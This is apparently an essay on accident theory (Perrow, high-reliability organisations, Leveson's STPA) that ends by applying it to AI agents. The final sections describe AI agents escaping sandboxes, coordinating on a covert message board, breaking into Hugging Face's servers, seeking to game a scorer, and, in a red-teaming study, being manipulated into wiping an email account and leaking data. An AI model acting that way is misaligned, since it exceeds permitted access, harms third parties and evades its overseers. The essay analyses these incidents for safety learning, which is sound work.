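*Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) uses this case to define the epistemic accident, in which a technical assumption turns out to be false even though engineers had good reasons to believe it. Boeing had divided the fuselage skin into panels 10 inches square, with straps between them to stop a tear from spreading. The design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches, and engineers believed that fatigue cracks grew slowly enough for inspectors to find them first.

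On this aircraft, tiny cracks had formed around a row of rivets. They suddenly joined into one crack longer than 40 inches, and the straps could not stop it. Even today, inspectors cannot detect cracks much smaller than 0.04 inches.

Boeing had tested for fatigue by pressurising and depressurising half a fuselage section 150,000 times, twice the number expected in the aircraft's life, and had found no major cracks. It expected the worst damage to come from a broken engine blade, so it also cut into a pressurised section with two 15-inch blades, and the skin tore safely as designed.

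But the test fuselage was new and properly bonded, and Boeing tested it in a dry laboratory. The Aloha aircraft dated from 1969, was one of the longest-serving 737s, and flew in warm, salty air. Flaws in the bonding had let salt water in between the metal sheets, which corroded them and strained the rivets. Boeing's 150,000 problem-free trials were good evidence about fuselages like the one it tested, but nobody realised that flawed bonding and corrosion put the Aloha aircraft in a different reference class.

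Downer distinguishes these epistemic accidents from Perrow's normal accidents. A normal accident results from a freak combination of events that will probably never recur, and engineers learn little about valves from one that sticks. An epistemic accident will probably recur, because every aircraft built on the same false assumption has the same weakness. Epistemic accidents are also more likely in new kinds of systems, and engineers can use what they learn from one to prevent the next.

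His claim that such accidents are unavoidable is harder to establish. The industry already knew that flaws in some early 737s caused skin cracking, and the NTSB called Aloha's maintenance programme deficient. The airline protested that it had met the regulator's requirements. People judge whether an assumption was reasonable after the accident, as Perrow does when he decides whether managers made avoidable mistakes. Still, a perfectly run airline following the accepted theory could have missed these cracks, and its clean record would not have exposed the mistake.

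### Whether near misses fill the gap

Near misses are more common than disasters, so they seem to offer the missing data. The 17 American chemical releases with the potential of Bhopal happened over 20 years, or 0.85 a year. To turn that into a disaster rate, an analyst needs the chance that such a release becomes a disaster:

disasters per year = dangerous releases per year × chance that a release becomes a disaster

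None of the 17 near misses became a disaster, so by the rule of three, the upper bound on the chance that one will is about 3/17. Multiplying by 17/20, the number of near misses per year, gives an upper bound of 3/20, or 0.15 disasters a year. Applying the rule directly to 20 years without a disaster gives the same bound, because the 17 cancels out. Counting the near misses therefore adds nothing unless the analyst has separate evidence about how close they came to disaster.

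Analysts can often find evidence of how likely a worse outcome was. The Flixborough chemical plant in England exploded on a Saturday in 1974, when few workers were on site and many townspeople were out shopping. An explosion at a random hour has about a one-in-four chance of falling within a 40-hour working week. Analysts can also look up wind directions and count the people living near a plant.

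Suppose one release in five happens near a large population, the wind blows towards the people one time in four, and half the time they get no useful warning. Then one release in 40 becomes a disaster, which at the American rate means one disaster every 47 years. This calculation again assumes that these factors are independent, which is doubtful because a company that neglects its storage tanks may also neglect its alarms and emergency plans.

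The NRC applies this method to reactors through its Accident Sequence Precursor Program. For each incident in which something failed, analysts estimate the chance that core damage would have followed. If ten incidents occurred over 2,000 reactor-years, each with a one in 1,000 chance of core damage, the implied rate would be about one damaged core per 200,000 reactor-years. According to Siu and colleagues, a 2012 study by Gallucci combined the programme's estimates with six actual accidents and put the rate at about one per 10,000 reactor-years for inland American reactors and one per 3,300 for coastal reactors worldwide.

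The estimates still depend on models of the plant. A model of Davis-Besse that assumed operators would leave the emergency injection running would have greatly underestimated the danger of the stuck valve in 1977. The incident was informative because someone noticed that the operators had shut off the injection, and analysts could then have corrected the model.

The near miss at Davis-Besse shared its causes with the accident at Three Mile Island, and it didn't end the same way mainly because the reactor was at low power. If only an outside condition like that separates a near miss from a disaster, the near miss is strong evidence of danger. The erosion of the Shuttle's O-rings was another near miss of this kind.

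Aloha is the opposite case. A small tear that stopped at a strap would have looked like a near miss and increased confidence in the straps. But the fatal failure happened by a different mechanism, which went from invisible cracks to a torn fuselage too quickly to leave many milder examples.

Wheatley and colleagues found signs of the same problem in nuclear accidents. The largest, which they call dragon-kings, seem to belong to a separate "runaway" group, more severe than the pattern of smaller accidents would predict. If so, extrapolating from small accidents would understate the large ones. The evidence is thin, since only 33 accidents had a score for the radiation released. Near-miss counts also depend on who reports them, as with the army's database before the collision over the Potomac.

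### A long record and a vivid disaster

People who know that some clean records prove little can wrongly distrust a good one. After the Potomac collision, a nervous passenger might have decided to drive instead of fly. American airlines carry roughly 800 million passengers a year. Even if a collision that killed 67 people happened every year, there would be about one death per 12 million trips. At the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, there is about one death per 180,000 drives of 500 miles, counting everyone killed on the road.

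The airline safety record is a reliable guide because there are millions of flights a year, and investigators look into every fatal crash. The death toll in a crash is also mostly limited by the number of people on board, so a single accident is unlikely to outweigh all previous ones the way Fukushima did. Airliners also change slowly. Downer notes that manufacturers were slow to adopt composite materials because they would have lost decades of experience with aluminium. In 1980 the head of the FAA told Congress that understanding aircraft was "a fifty-, sixty- or seventy-year process".

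The collision was still important evidence about a smaller group of flights, those landing where helicopters pass just below them. A passenger flying into Washington in 2024 could have learned more about that danger from the 15,214 close encounters near the airport than from the safety record of all other flights in the country.

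## Whether such accidents can be prevented

Airliners rarely crash, although Perrow's theory counts them among the systems in which accidents are inevitable. If people can prevent such accidents, it should be possible to identify airline practices that others could copy. Perrow, researchers who study high reliability organisations, and Nancy Leveson, whose later work is on safety engineering, disagree about whether and how people can prevent such accidents.

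### Giving some systems up

Perrow advised governments to judge each technology by how catastrophic its accidents could be and what it would cost to do without it. He would have abandoned nuclear weapons and nuclear power, restricted some shipping and genetic engineering, and kept chemical plants and airliners with modest improvements. Where a society keeps a dangerous system, he wanted its designers to make it simpler and less tightly coupled.

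Closing a plant prevents accidents there, but whatever replaces it has its own risks. A country without reactors may burn more coal, which harms people every day through air pollution, even without an accident. Perrow's method accounts for this by comparing alternatives, but his verdict on nuclear power then depends on the probability and size of a meltdown, which can't be estimated from his theory.

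Dulac and colleagues accept that complexity and coupling raise the risk, but they call Charles Perrow's conclusion that such accidents are inevitable too pessimistic, because redundancy is the only engineering remedy he considers. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, or shape connectors so that a wire fits only the right socket. Neither step makes the system more complicated. Some protection also works even if nobody foresees the cause of the accident. Lifeboats are useful whatever sinks the ship, and the containment building at Three Mile Island held although the crew never understood the combination of failures inside. This weakens the argument that accidents can't be prevented because there are millions of possible combinations of failures to test, but only where the protection is strong enough, and the containments at Fukushima leaked.

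Perrow also treats each industry as a single case. Leveson and colleagues point out that engineers choose how complex and tightly coupled to make a design, so two nuclear reactors can differ greatly in both respects. Perrow's argument may justify rejecting a particular reactor without justifying a ban on all of them.

### Organisations that rarely fail

In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that did dangerous work but rarely had disasters. The psychologist Karl Weick soon joined them. They worked mainly with the US Navy's aircraft carriers, American air traffic control and the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric.

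*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes how aircraft land on carriers. A hook on the aircraft catches a cable on the deck, and machinery below absorbs the pull. The crew must adjust four sets of this machinery to the weight of every arriving aircraft. Too heavy a setting can tear the hook out, and too light a setting lets the aircraft roll into the sea. By April 1987, aircraft had landed on the USS Enterprise 250,000 times, which took about a million settings, with no record of an aircraft lost to a wrong one. Experienced crew thought there had been six or seven serious errors in the whole fleet in 20 years, which the researchers converted to about one per million settings.

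Much of the crew was about 20 years old, and almost all of it changed every 40 months. Rochlin and colleagues credited the record to constant training and overlapping checks. As many as a dozen people listened for anything unusual while the settings were read out. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had a duty to stop flights if they saw a danger, and nobody punished a sailor who turned out to be wrong.

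Perrow had doubted that an organisation could combine central command with local discretion. The Berkeley researchers thought carriers did it by switching between the two, with ordinary hierarchy on quiet days and decisions passing to whoever knew most in an emergency. Weick and others later described five habits of such organisations, which Dekker, Zimmermann and Woods (2022), in *High-reliability organizations invest in resilience*, summarise:

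- They look for signs of failure, even when things are going well.
- They distrust simple explanations.
- They keep track of what is happening in operations at each moment.
- They prepare to contain errors as well as prevent them.
- They let expertise outrank seniority when necessary.

### How much the carriers prove

Roberts defined a high reliability organisation as one that could have had a catastrophe tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac and colleagues object that almost any organisation meets this definition. A plant that could explode at any second has 86,400 chances a day, so it could explode daily and still have avoided tens of thousands of explosions. The definition is easy to meet even with a stricter count. By the rule of three, 30,000 avoided disasters rule out only rates above one in 10,000. An aircraft carrier may make 1,000 settings on a busy day, and if each could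 cause a disaster, that rate would mean about one every ten such days.

The million cable settings are better evidence, but they cover only one task. Dulac and colleagues say that the accident rate for carrier landings is high compared with many other dangerous activities, and that the Navy usually blames the pilot. So the cable crews may be extremely reliable even though landing on a carrier remains dangerous.

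The researchers also chose organisations because of their good records. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, acknowledges that most work in the field still does this, that researchers don't agree on a definition, and that the original team studied only parts of larger organisations. Without a comparison group, the studies can't show whether organisations with frequent disasters also train constantly and cross-check everything. La Porte himself thought the traits might be necessary but not sufficient.

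One observation partly avoids this problem because it compares an organisation with its own usual practice. The Navy shortened one carrier's training before deployment by two weeks to save money, so the ship had to finish training during a difficult exercise. Rochlin and colleagues saw higher risks to people and equipment, but they did not measure the difference, and no disaster followed.

After the USS Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the US Navy began SUBSAFE, a programme that deals only with keeping water out of the hull and recovering if it gets in. In the previous half-century, the Navy had lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. Leveson and colleagues report that in SUBSAFE's first 45 years, the Navy lost none through a failure of hull integrity. Submarines also improved in other ways, but luck is unlikely to explain so large a change. Leveson and colleagues call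 the programme astoundingly successful but doubt that others can easily copy it. Flooding always ruins a submarine's mission, so safety and performance rarely conflict, and the Navy has no competitors to undercut it.

Good habits can also disappear quickly. In February 2001 the submarine USS Greeneville surfaced beneath a Japanese training ship near Hawaii, and nine people died. APSF (2003), an American newsletter on anaesthesia patient safety, reports that two crew members did not question their captain although their jobs required it, and concludes that the boat went from high to low reliability within hours. That may be true, but then the "high reliability" label is of little use to an inspector, because it could be out of date within hours. And if an organisation loses the label whenever it has an accident, high reliability organisations have no accidents by definition.

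Leveson and colleagues mainly object that carriers and air traffic control are not the kind of system Perrow worried about. Controllers keep aircraft miles apart and divide the sky into sectors that interact as little as possible. In peacetime, a carrier can delay landings or send aircraft elsewhere. The sailor's authority to stop flights works because stopping is almost always safe over an empty sea. At a busy airport, however, pilots who correctly abandoned a landing have come close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway, because they could not know what else was moving. On this view, the Berkeley findings support Perrow, since the systems with few accidents were loosely coupled.

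The objection does not apply to every case the researchers studied. Roberts names the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant as one of the original three, and reactors are tightly coupled. But the plant's clean record is weak evidence that such accidents can be prevented. At the worldwide rate of about one damaged core per 1,900 reactor-years, two average reactors running for 40 years, or 80 reactor-years in total, would have a 96 per cent chance of avoiding core damage.

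### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

In *The limits of safety* (1993), Sagan compared Perrow's theory with the Berkeley group's by studying the American nuclear arsenal. This case should have favoured the Berkeley group's theory, since the arsenal had military discipline, layers of backups and every reason to put safety first. Both theories could explain why nobody had ever started a nuclear war by accident, so he searched formerly classified archives for close calls.

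One such accident happened during the Cuban missile crisis, on the night of 25 October 1962. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it, and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm was wired wrongly, so it gave the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

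In January 1968 a B-52 bomber carrying four nuclear bombs crashed near the early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland. It had been circling there as a backup, so that if the military lost contact with the radar, the crew could report whether someone had attacked it. If the bomber had hit the radar, the backup itself could have caused the loss of contact.

Sagan's abstract, *Limits of safety*, gives three reasons for his pessimism. Backups in complex organisations often create hidden shared causes of failure. Tight coupling lets one failure spread quickly. People protect their own interests, which limits what the organisation learns from near misses. He concluded that the remedies the Berkeley group admired had not made the arsenal safe.

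Leveson and colleagues reply that the same incidents could show how lucky the United States was or how well its defences worked. At Thule, the bombs' conventional explosives went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. To choose between the two readings, we would need to know how likely such an incident is to become a catastrophe, and no one has a reliable figure for that. Sagan's evidence about learning is stronger because it doesn't depend on whether luck prevented a catastrophe. If officers covered up incidents or misunderstood them, the people running the arsenal lacked one of the habits that are supposed to produce high reliability.

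### Safety as a problem of control

Leveson rejects the assumption, which she finds in both theories, that accidents begin with something failing. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), she uses the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, as a counterexample.

Operators were restarting a reactor after replacing its catalyst, and the procedure was to warm it with a liquid called ethylbenzene. Earlier tests had shown that the liquid did not react with the catalyst, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. The two reacted and produced gas. When liquid in a neighbouring vessel rose above its limit, an automatic system closed the outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, where the plant burned off waste gas. Closing the outlet also trapped the gas. Every safety device worked as designed, but the pressure rose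 faster than the relief valves could release it, and the reactor exploded.

Leveson asks whether the people and machines in charge can keep a system within safe limits. She describes each of them as a controller that gives commands, receives feedback and holds a belief about the state of the equipment, which she calls a process model. Accidents often happen when that belief is wrong. At Three Mile Island, for example, the crew believed a relief valve was closed when it was stuck open.

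Her method of hazard analysis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps:

1. List the losses to avoid and the hazardous states that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control loops, including managers and regulators where they matter.
3. For each command, find the circumstances in which it would be unsafe.
4. Work out why a controller might give an unsafe command, or fail to give a necessary one.

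The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999 shows how this works, although investigators had to infer the cause because the craft sent no data during its descent. The loss to avoid is a crash, and the hazard is falling without engine power. In the relevant loop, the landing software is the controller, its command is "shut down the engines", and its feedback comes from sensors in the legs that detect contact with the ground. The third step then examines that command:

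| How the command could be unsafe | Result for the lander |
|---|---|
| The software never gives it | The engines keep firing on the ground and may tip the craft over |
| The software gives it in the wrong state | The engines stop in mid-air and the craft falls |
| The software gives it too late | The craft may tip over before the engines stop |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | Does not apply to a single shutdown command |

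In the fourth step, analysts look for reasons the software might register a landing while the craft was still in the air. The legs unfolded during the descent, and the jolt made their sensors send a brief false signal, which engineers knew about and considered normal. The software treated the signal as a landing and stopped the engines. The legs, sensors, software and engines all met their specifications, so a search for broken parts would have found nothing. The analysis instead leads to a new requirement that the software ignore any contact signal sent before the final approach.

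This is harder than it looks in hindsight, because somebody in the room has to know about the noise. The method's advantage is that the leg engineers and the programmers have to answer the same question. At Moerdijk everyone believed the catalyst was harmless, and an STPA team might have believed it too. Leveson recommends writing down the assumptions behind a design and monitoring them, which at Moerdijk would have meant checking whether the catalyst had changed, but this works only for assumptions people realise they are making.

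Her best comparison comes from a fertiliser plant. Before it opened, a team of specialists carried out a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the chemical industry's usual method for working out what happens if a flow, temperature or pressure deviates from its intended value. The team recommended 436 actions but missed a flaw in how the plant's automatic controls handled a gas supply valve, and that flaw later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A second team, who knew nothing about the fire, then applied STPA using only the information available before the plant opened. They found the flaw with less than half the people and time the first team had used.

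The result is impressive, but researchers chose a plant where HAZOP was already known to have missed a hazard, so it could not have outperformed STPA on that hazard. A fairer trial would choose plants before anyone knew what would go wrong and count what each method missed. Leveson, who developed STPA, says that scientific comparisons in the process industry are only beginning. Her broader theory shares a weakness with Perrow's, because after any accident an analyst can say that control was inadequate.

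### Whether the theories conflict

Perrow says accidents will happen eventually, and the Berkeley researchers say good organisations can make them rare. Both can be right. Suppose 100 identical plants run for 40 years, and under ordinary management each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a system accident per year. The industry should then expect four accidents. If excellent management cuts the rate tenfold, the expected number falls to 0.4, but there is still a 33 per cent chance of at least one.

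According to Dekker and colleagues, Roberts found that aircraft carriers coped with complexity partly by keeping jobs separate and using direct sources of information. Perrow lists separate subsystems and direct information among the features of linear systems. To that extent, the carriers were safe because they had become less like the systems he considered most prone to accidents.

Researchers still disagree about redundancy. The Berkeley group counted it as a strength, while Perrow and Sagan see it as a source of new failures. Leveson and colleagues resolve much of this by noting that the Berkeley group studied backups against random breakdowns in loosely coupled systems, while Perrow was writing about design errors in tightly coupled ones. Researchers also disagree about whether organisations can learn honestly from close calls when careers are at stake. The answer probably varies between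 organisations, and a regulator can find out only by examining each one.

### What prevention costs

All three positions lead to practical measures, but the evidence for those measures is uneven. Leveson and colleagues simulated NASA's plans to return to the Moon and found that pushing for speed seriously harmed safety and shortened the schedule by less than 2 per cent, because mistakes caused rework. Attending to safety early saved both time and money in the simulation. However, the model was built by people who favour early safety work, and it doesn't show that every safety measure pays for itself.

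Simplification is the most direct way to reduce unexpected interactions. It usually makes a system less efficient, as with the CANDU reactors that Perrow admired. Simplification can also remove slack. The gas that escaped at Bhopal came from a storage tank. A plant that made the gas only as needed would have had far less to release, but it would have lost the buffer that let the rest of the plant keep working when one stage stopped. The evidence for simplification is mostly engineering arguments and individual cases like Bhopal, because hardly anyone has compared simple and complex versions of the same plant.

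There is better evidence for slack. Wolf's refinery study linked greater resources to fewer toxic releases, and much of air traffic control's safety record comes from keeping aircraft well apart. But slack leaves capacity unused, and owners under pressure will be tempted to use it.

Circuit breakers stop trouble from spreading by cutting a connection. In software, they stop one service from sending requests to another that is failing, which prevents the repeated requests that keep many metastable failures going. AT&T's engineers did something similar by hand to end the 1990 outage. But a breaker can start a cascade, as happened when Spain's solar plants disconnected to protect themselves. When China introduced automatic trading halts in January 2016, share prices fell so fast towards the limit that the halts closed the market twice in the first four trading days, and the regulator withdrew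 them. Breakers need to be tested together, because breakers that are sensible individually may cause failures in combination.

Introducing changes in stages limits how many parts a new fault can reach. Carriers adopt a new method only after one unit has shown in the field that it works, and AT&T would probably have had a smaller outage if some of its switches had kept the old program. But staging delays improvements and requires running two versions together, which creates new combinations of parts. Leveson and colleagues think that air traffic control stayed safe partly because it hardly changed for 30 years, but that this also led to crowded skies. Staging also can't expose a fault that causes failure only under rare conditions, as Microsoft's did.

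Failure injection means breaking part of a system on purpose to see whether the rest copes. Netflix built a program, Chaos Monkey, that randomly switches off the company's servers during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. Most of the evidence for the technique is testimony from companies that use it. A test can mislead if the staged failure differs from the real one, as in Boeing's fuselage test. It can also cause an accident. Disconnecting a power line could black out a network with no spare capacity, and Chernobyl's reactor exploded during a safety test.

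Incident reporting costs less than redesign, although it takes staff time and can become mere paperwork. Dekker and colleagues think it helps most in moderately safe industries such as chemicals, where accidents involve the same kinds of events as small incidents. The Moerdijk accident supports this, because the changed catalyst had already caused similar incidents at other Shell plants. Dekker and colleagues argue that in very safe industries, accidents tend to arise from normal work, and error reports are less useful for predicting them.

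A reporting system also has to record errors that are caught in time. On the carriers Rochlin and colleagues studied, a wrong cable setting that someone corrected in time was not reportable, so nobody wrote it down. A log of those corrections would have shown how often the first check failed and how much the Navy was relying on the other checks.

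## How failures interact in AI systems

Perrow wrote about machines that trained crews operate, but researchers applied his theory to AI before AI models could do much by themselves. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018) asked whether catastrophic errors were inevitable as AI spread into policing, surgery and weapons. He cited Perrow's argument that they were, but sided with the Berkeley researchers. He argued that people should use AI in dangerous work only where they and the software can together function as a high reliability organisation.

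One of his examples was face recognition, which police in South Wales had used at 15 public events. It found 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms, so about nine alarms in ten were wrong. Staff with time to check every alarm could cope with that error rate. An officer whose body camera raised the same alarm during a confrontation with someone who might be armed could not, even though the software is equally unreliable in both cases.

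Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, accepted more of Perrow's theory. They argued that any system will have normal accidents if it is large enough, and that AI components make them more common because operators understand the system less well. Their most interesting example comes from the 1970s and 1980s, when engineers used controllers that kept re-estimating how the plant they were running behaved. During long calm periods, the plant's signals carried too little information to keep the estimates accurate, so the estimates drifted while the output still looked fine. The bad estimates eventually made the plant burst into oscillation, which gave the controller enough information to correct itself.

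Both works argue from analogy, and neither tests Perrow's premises on a working AI system. They also predate today's AI agents. In 2021, Williams and Yampolskiy could still write that AI can do harm only with the power people put directly under its control.

### What makes AI agents complex

An AI agent combines a language model with software that lets it run commands, send messages and keep notes between sessions. Several of the features on Perrow's list of complex systems apply to it:

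| Perrow's feature | In AI agents |
|---|---|
| Limited understanding of the process | Developers can't predict from a model's internals how it will respond to every input |
| Common-mode connections | Many agents run on the same model and use the same services |
| Feedback loops | Agents reread and rewrite their own notes and instructions |
| Indirect information | People learn what an agent did largely from its own reports and logs |

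Agents also have a kind of hidden link that Perrow's plants lacked. A language model receives its owner's instructions, a stranger's email and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell instructions from information. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a structural feature of such systems that better engineering won't remove. Any message an agent reads could therefore affect anything the agent is able to do, which makes these links harder to list than the pipes in a chemical plant.

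Shapira and colleagues set up six AI agents and had twenty AI researchers spend two weeks trying to manipulate them. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine, with access to the chat service Discord, files that persisted from day to day and an unrestricted command line. Most also handled email. Four used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The paper describes 11 cases in which the agents failed and five in which they mostly resisted.

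The paper gives no failure rates. The researchers wanted to show that certain weaknesses exist, which takes only one example of each, and they didn't write up every attack that failed. The 11 cases show how particular failures came about, but an ordinary user can't use them to estimate how often to expect trouble.

Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate an agent's owner. One changed a display name to match the owner's, and the agent detected the change. The same person then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no access to the earlier conversation or the suspicions it had recorded there, so it accepted the name and deleted its own files on request.

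### One wiped email account

The first case in the study shows how weaknesses that seem tolerable separately can combine. A researcher who did not own the agent Ash emailed it a fictional password and asked it to keep the secret. Ash agreed, but then revealed that a secret existed. She asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it looked for other ways and eventually offered to reset its whole email account. She approved, and did so again when Ash asked a second time.

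Ash wiped its email setup and reported that the secret was gone, but its owner could still see the message in the mailbox on the provider's website. He also had to reinstall the email software by hand.

| Weakness | Why it could seem tolerable |
|---|---|
| Ash had no tool for deleting a single email | It could do most email work without one |
| It took requests from people other than its owner | Its job included answering other people's messages |
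| Nothing limited what it could change | It ran on a separate machine, away from anyone's personal files |
| It asked the person making the request to confirm | Asking for confirmation usually catches mistakes |
| Wiping the local setup left the provider's copy untouched | Email normally works this way |

If Ash had had a deletion tool, it could have deleted just the one email. If it had needed its owner's permission to do the reset, he would presumably have refused. Because of the last weakness, the damage also achieved nothing.

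The case fits only half of Perrow's theory. The interaction was complex but not tightly coupled, since nothing hurried Ash, which asked for approval twice. That places the case with universities on Perrow's chart. A person was also steering the agent towards trouble, unlike in a polisher valve failure.

### Agents that check one another

Dietterich recommended building AI systems from several different models, so that one model's critical error would not decide the outcome. Models often make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit, and agents that talk to each other can cause another problem.

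In another of the cases, a researcher posing as the owner of two agents emailed them to say that an impostor had taken over his email and Discord accounts. Both agents refused to believe it. They checked by messaging the Discord account that had supposedly been taken over, and received a reply saying that the sender was still their creator. Each agent then treated the other's agreement as support, and one called this "good redundancy". The claim was false, so they were right. If it had been true, both would have been wrong because they relied on the account the impostor controlled. The second agent therefore added no protection, although a log of correct and incorrect decisions would have recorded two successes.

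Links between agents can spread warnings as well as mistakes. In the same study, one agent refused a researcher's request to move a file, while another complied. When the two discussed the request, the first warned the second that it looked like an attempt to probe their systems, and they agreed to be more cautious.

Agents can also keep each other busy to no purpose. When a researcher told two of them to reply to each other's messages, they kept going for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). This used little compute, and there was plenty of time to stop it. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cemri and others that found similar circular exchanges and wasteful spirals in seven frameworks for running several agents together.

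### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. Its test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, and in each one an agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep them away from the internet and from each other. Between 11 and 13 July, some of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

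The two main accounts come from OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI published a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a longer technical report. METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to OpenAI for six days.

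Several conditions combined, and most had a sensible purpose:

| Condition | How it arose |
|---|---|
| No model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and some were impossible | It is hard to establish in advance whether an agent can exploit a given flaw |
| The main model involved, an unreleased research model, rarely gave up | OpenAI had trained it to be persistent |
| Agents in separate sandboxes used the same service to install software | It let them get software without open access to the internet |
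| Agents had learned to leave notes for one another | OpenAI trains models to work in teams, and the habit probably spread to tasks meant for one agent |
| The safeguards that protect customers were off | The test was meant to measure what the models could do without them |
| OpenAI's monitors, which scan a model's written reasoning, did not cover the test | OpenAI had applied them to many training runs and most internal coding work, but not here |

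In May, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent that lacked a file during training left a note in the software service asking others to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own. Late that month, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using the message board, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop.

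On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI took it offline the next day, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. By 8 July agents had found more flaws, reached the internet and built a new message board.

METR counted about 1,200 agents on that board between 8 and 13 July, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had started. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack, running commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and obtaining some private data. Unsolved tasks were 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

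The attack could not have improved any agent's score. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task, and OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they obtained it. But the agents had read a published description of the test, which said that the scorer does check this. They went looking for information about the scorer, and the search led to Hugging Face. METR considers the search for this information the main motive, whereas OpenAI puts more weight on the agents looking for solutions.

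### Whether pausing the software would have been enough

Parts of this incident moved too fast for people to keep up. OpenAI reports that agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. They also passed work to each other without anyone checking it. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real systems outside the test. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued.

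People reacted much more slowly. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected. An alert on 19 July about activity inside OpenAI's systems led the company to its own agents.

But software has more slack than a reactor, because its owners can stop it without cooling it down. When OpenAI did act, it ended the tests, shut 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and by 25 July had stopped all use of the research model. A test is also easy to postpone. No customer was waiting for the results on 8 July, and OpenAI would have lost some research time by waiting a week. By Perrow's criteria, a process that can wait is loosely coupled, so the tight coupling on OpenAI's side was partly a choice.

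The pause in early July failed because OpenAI didn't yet know what needed fixing. Rebuilding the service deleted the old messages, but the model still had the habit, acquired in training, of looking for a message board. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. The owners of a system like this have to restore the service, the stored files and the model to a safe state to roll it back, but an ordinary repair covers only the service.

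Restoring an AI agent from a backup cannot undo a disclosure. In the *Agents of Chaos* study, one agent refused to give a stranger the Social Security number in an email, then handed over the full text of the email, including the number. The data was fictional.

### The case for a normal accident

OpenAI's technical report attributes the behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, a persistent model and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. This is close to Perrow's definition of a system accident. The shared service linked agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart, much as the cargo tank on the *Dauntless Colocotronis* was linked to the engine room. The people dealing with the crash on 5 July saw a damaged service, and the leaders of the response did not recognise the message board's importance.

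*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), an essay by a writer on the history of hacking, uses Perrow's term and argues that society should expect such incidents and even welcome them, because people learn from failures. It compares the break-in to the Morris worm of 1988, a student's program meant only to measure the size of the early internet. A bug made the worm spread out of control, and it disabled about 6,000 machines. The comparison is useful for understanding what institutions do after an incident, but the worm is a poor example of a normal accident because one mistake in one program explains most of the damage.

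It is also doubtful that the combination was "rare". Every run of the test included the unsolved tasks and the persistent model. Impossible tasks had already led agents to probe the shared service in May, and agents took administrator control of it in June. METR found that when the attack on Hugging Face began, 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours, and over 90 per cent of them joined in. OpenAI may not have expected the combination, but trouble was likely once it existed.

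### The case for an avoidable error

Perrow would probably have considered this incident avoidable and excluded it from his theory, as he did Bhopal and Chernobyl. OpenAI had warnings in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, it should have responded sooner to some early signals. The creators of ExploitGym had also said that some of its tasks might be impossible.

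The safeguards also already existed, but the decision to test the models without the usual protections removed several of them at once. OpenAI found that its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the instructions and software its customers get can reduce agents' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test more than a hundredfold.

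These figures are OpenAI's own, and METR's investigation did not cover safeguards or OpenAI's response. OpenAI had also improved its monitoring during the investigation, using what it had learned about this kind of behaviour, so the monitor it would have had in July might have done worse. A hundredfold reduction would not necessarily have prevented the incident. If it applied equally to the 1,200 agents on the board, about a dozen would have remained, and one agent was enough to start the board.

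This alert, too, is easier to judge in hindsight. On 27 June the staff on call saw agents behaving like hackers in a hacking test, which is easy to dismiss. But they had already traced the alert to the message board, so they had more information than the crew at Three Mile Island, and they would have lost little by stopping. Aircraft carriers let even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck make a similar decision to stop. OpenAI has since moved towards that rule. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

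### Agents that search for gaps

Perrow's theory does not account for a component that searches for weaknesses in the others. At Hugging Face, agents found flaws by searching for them and kept the ones that worked.

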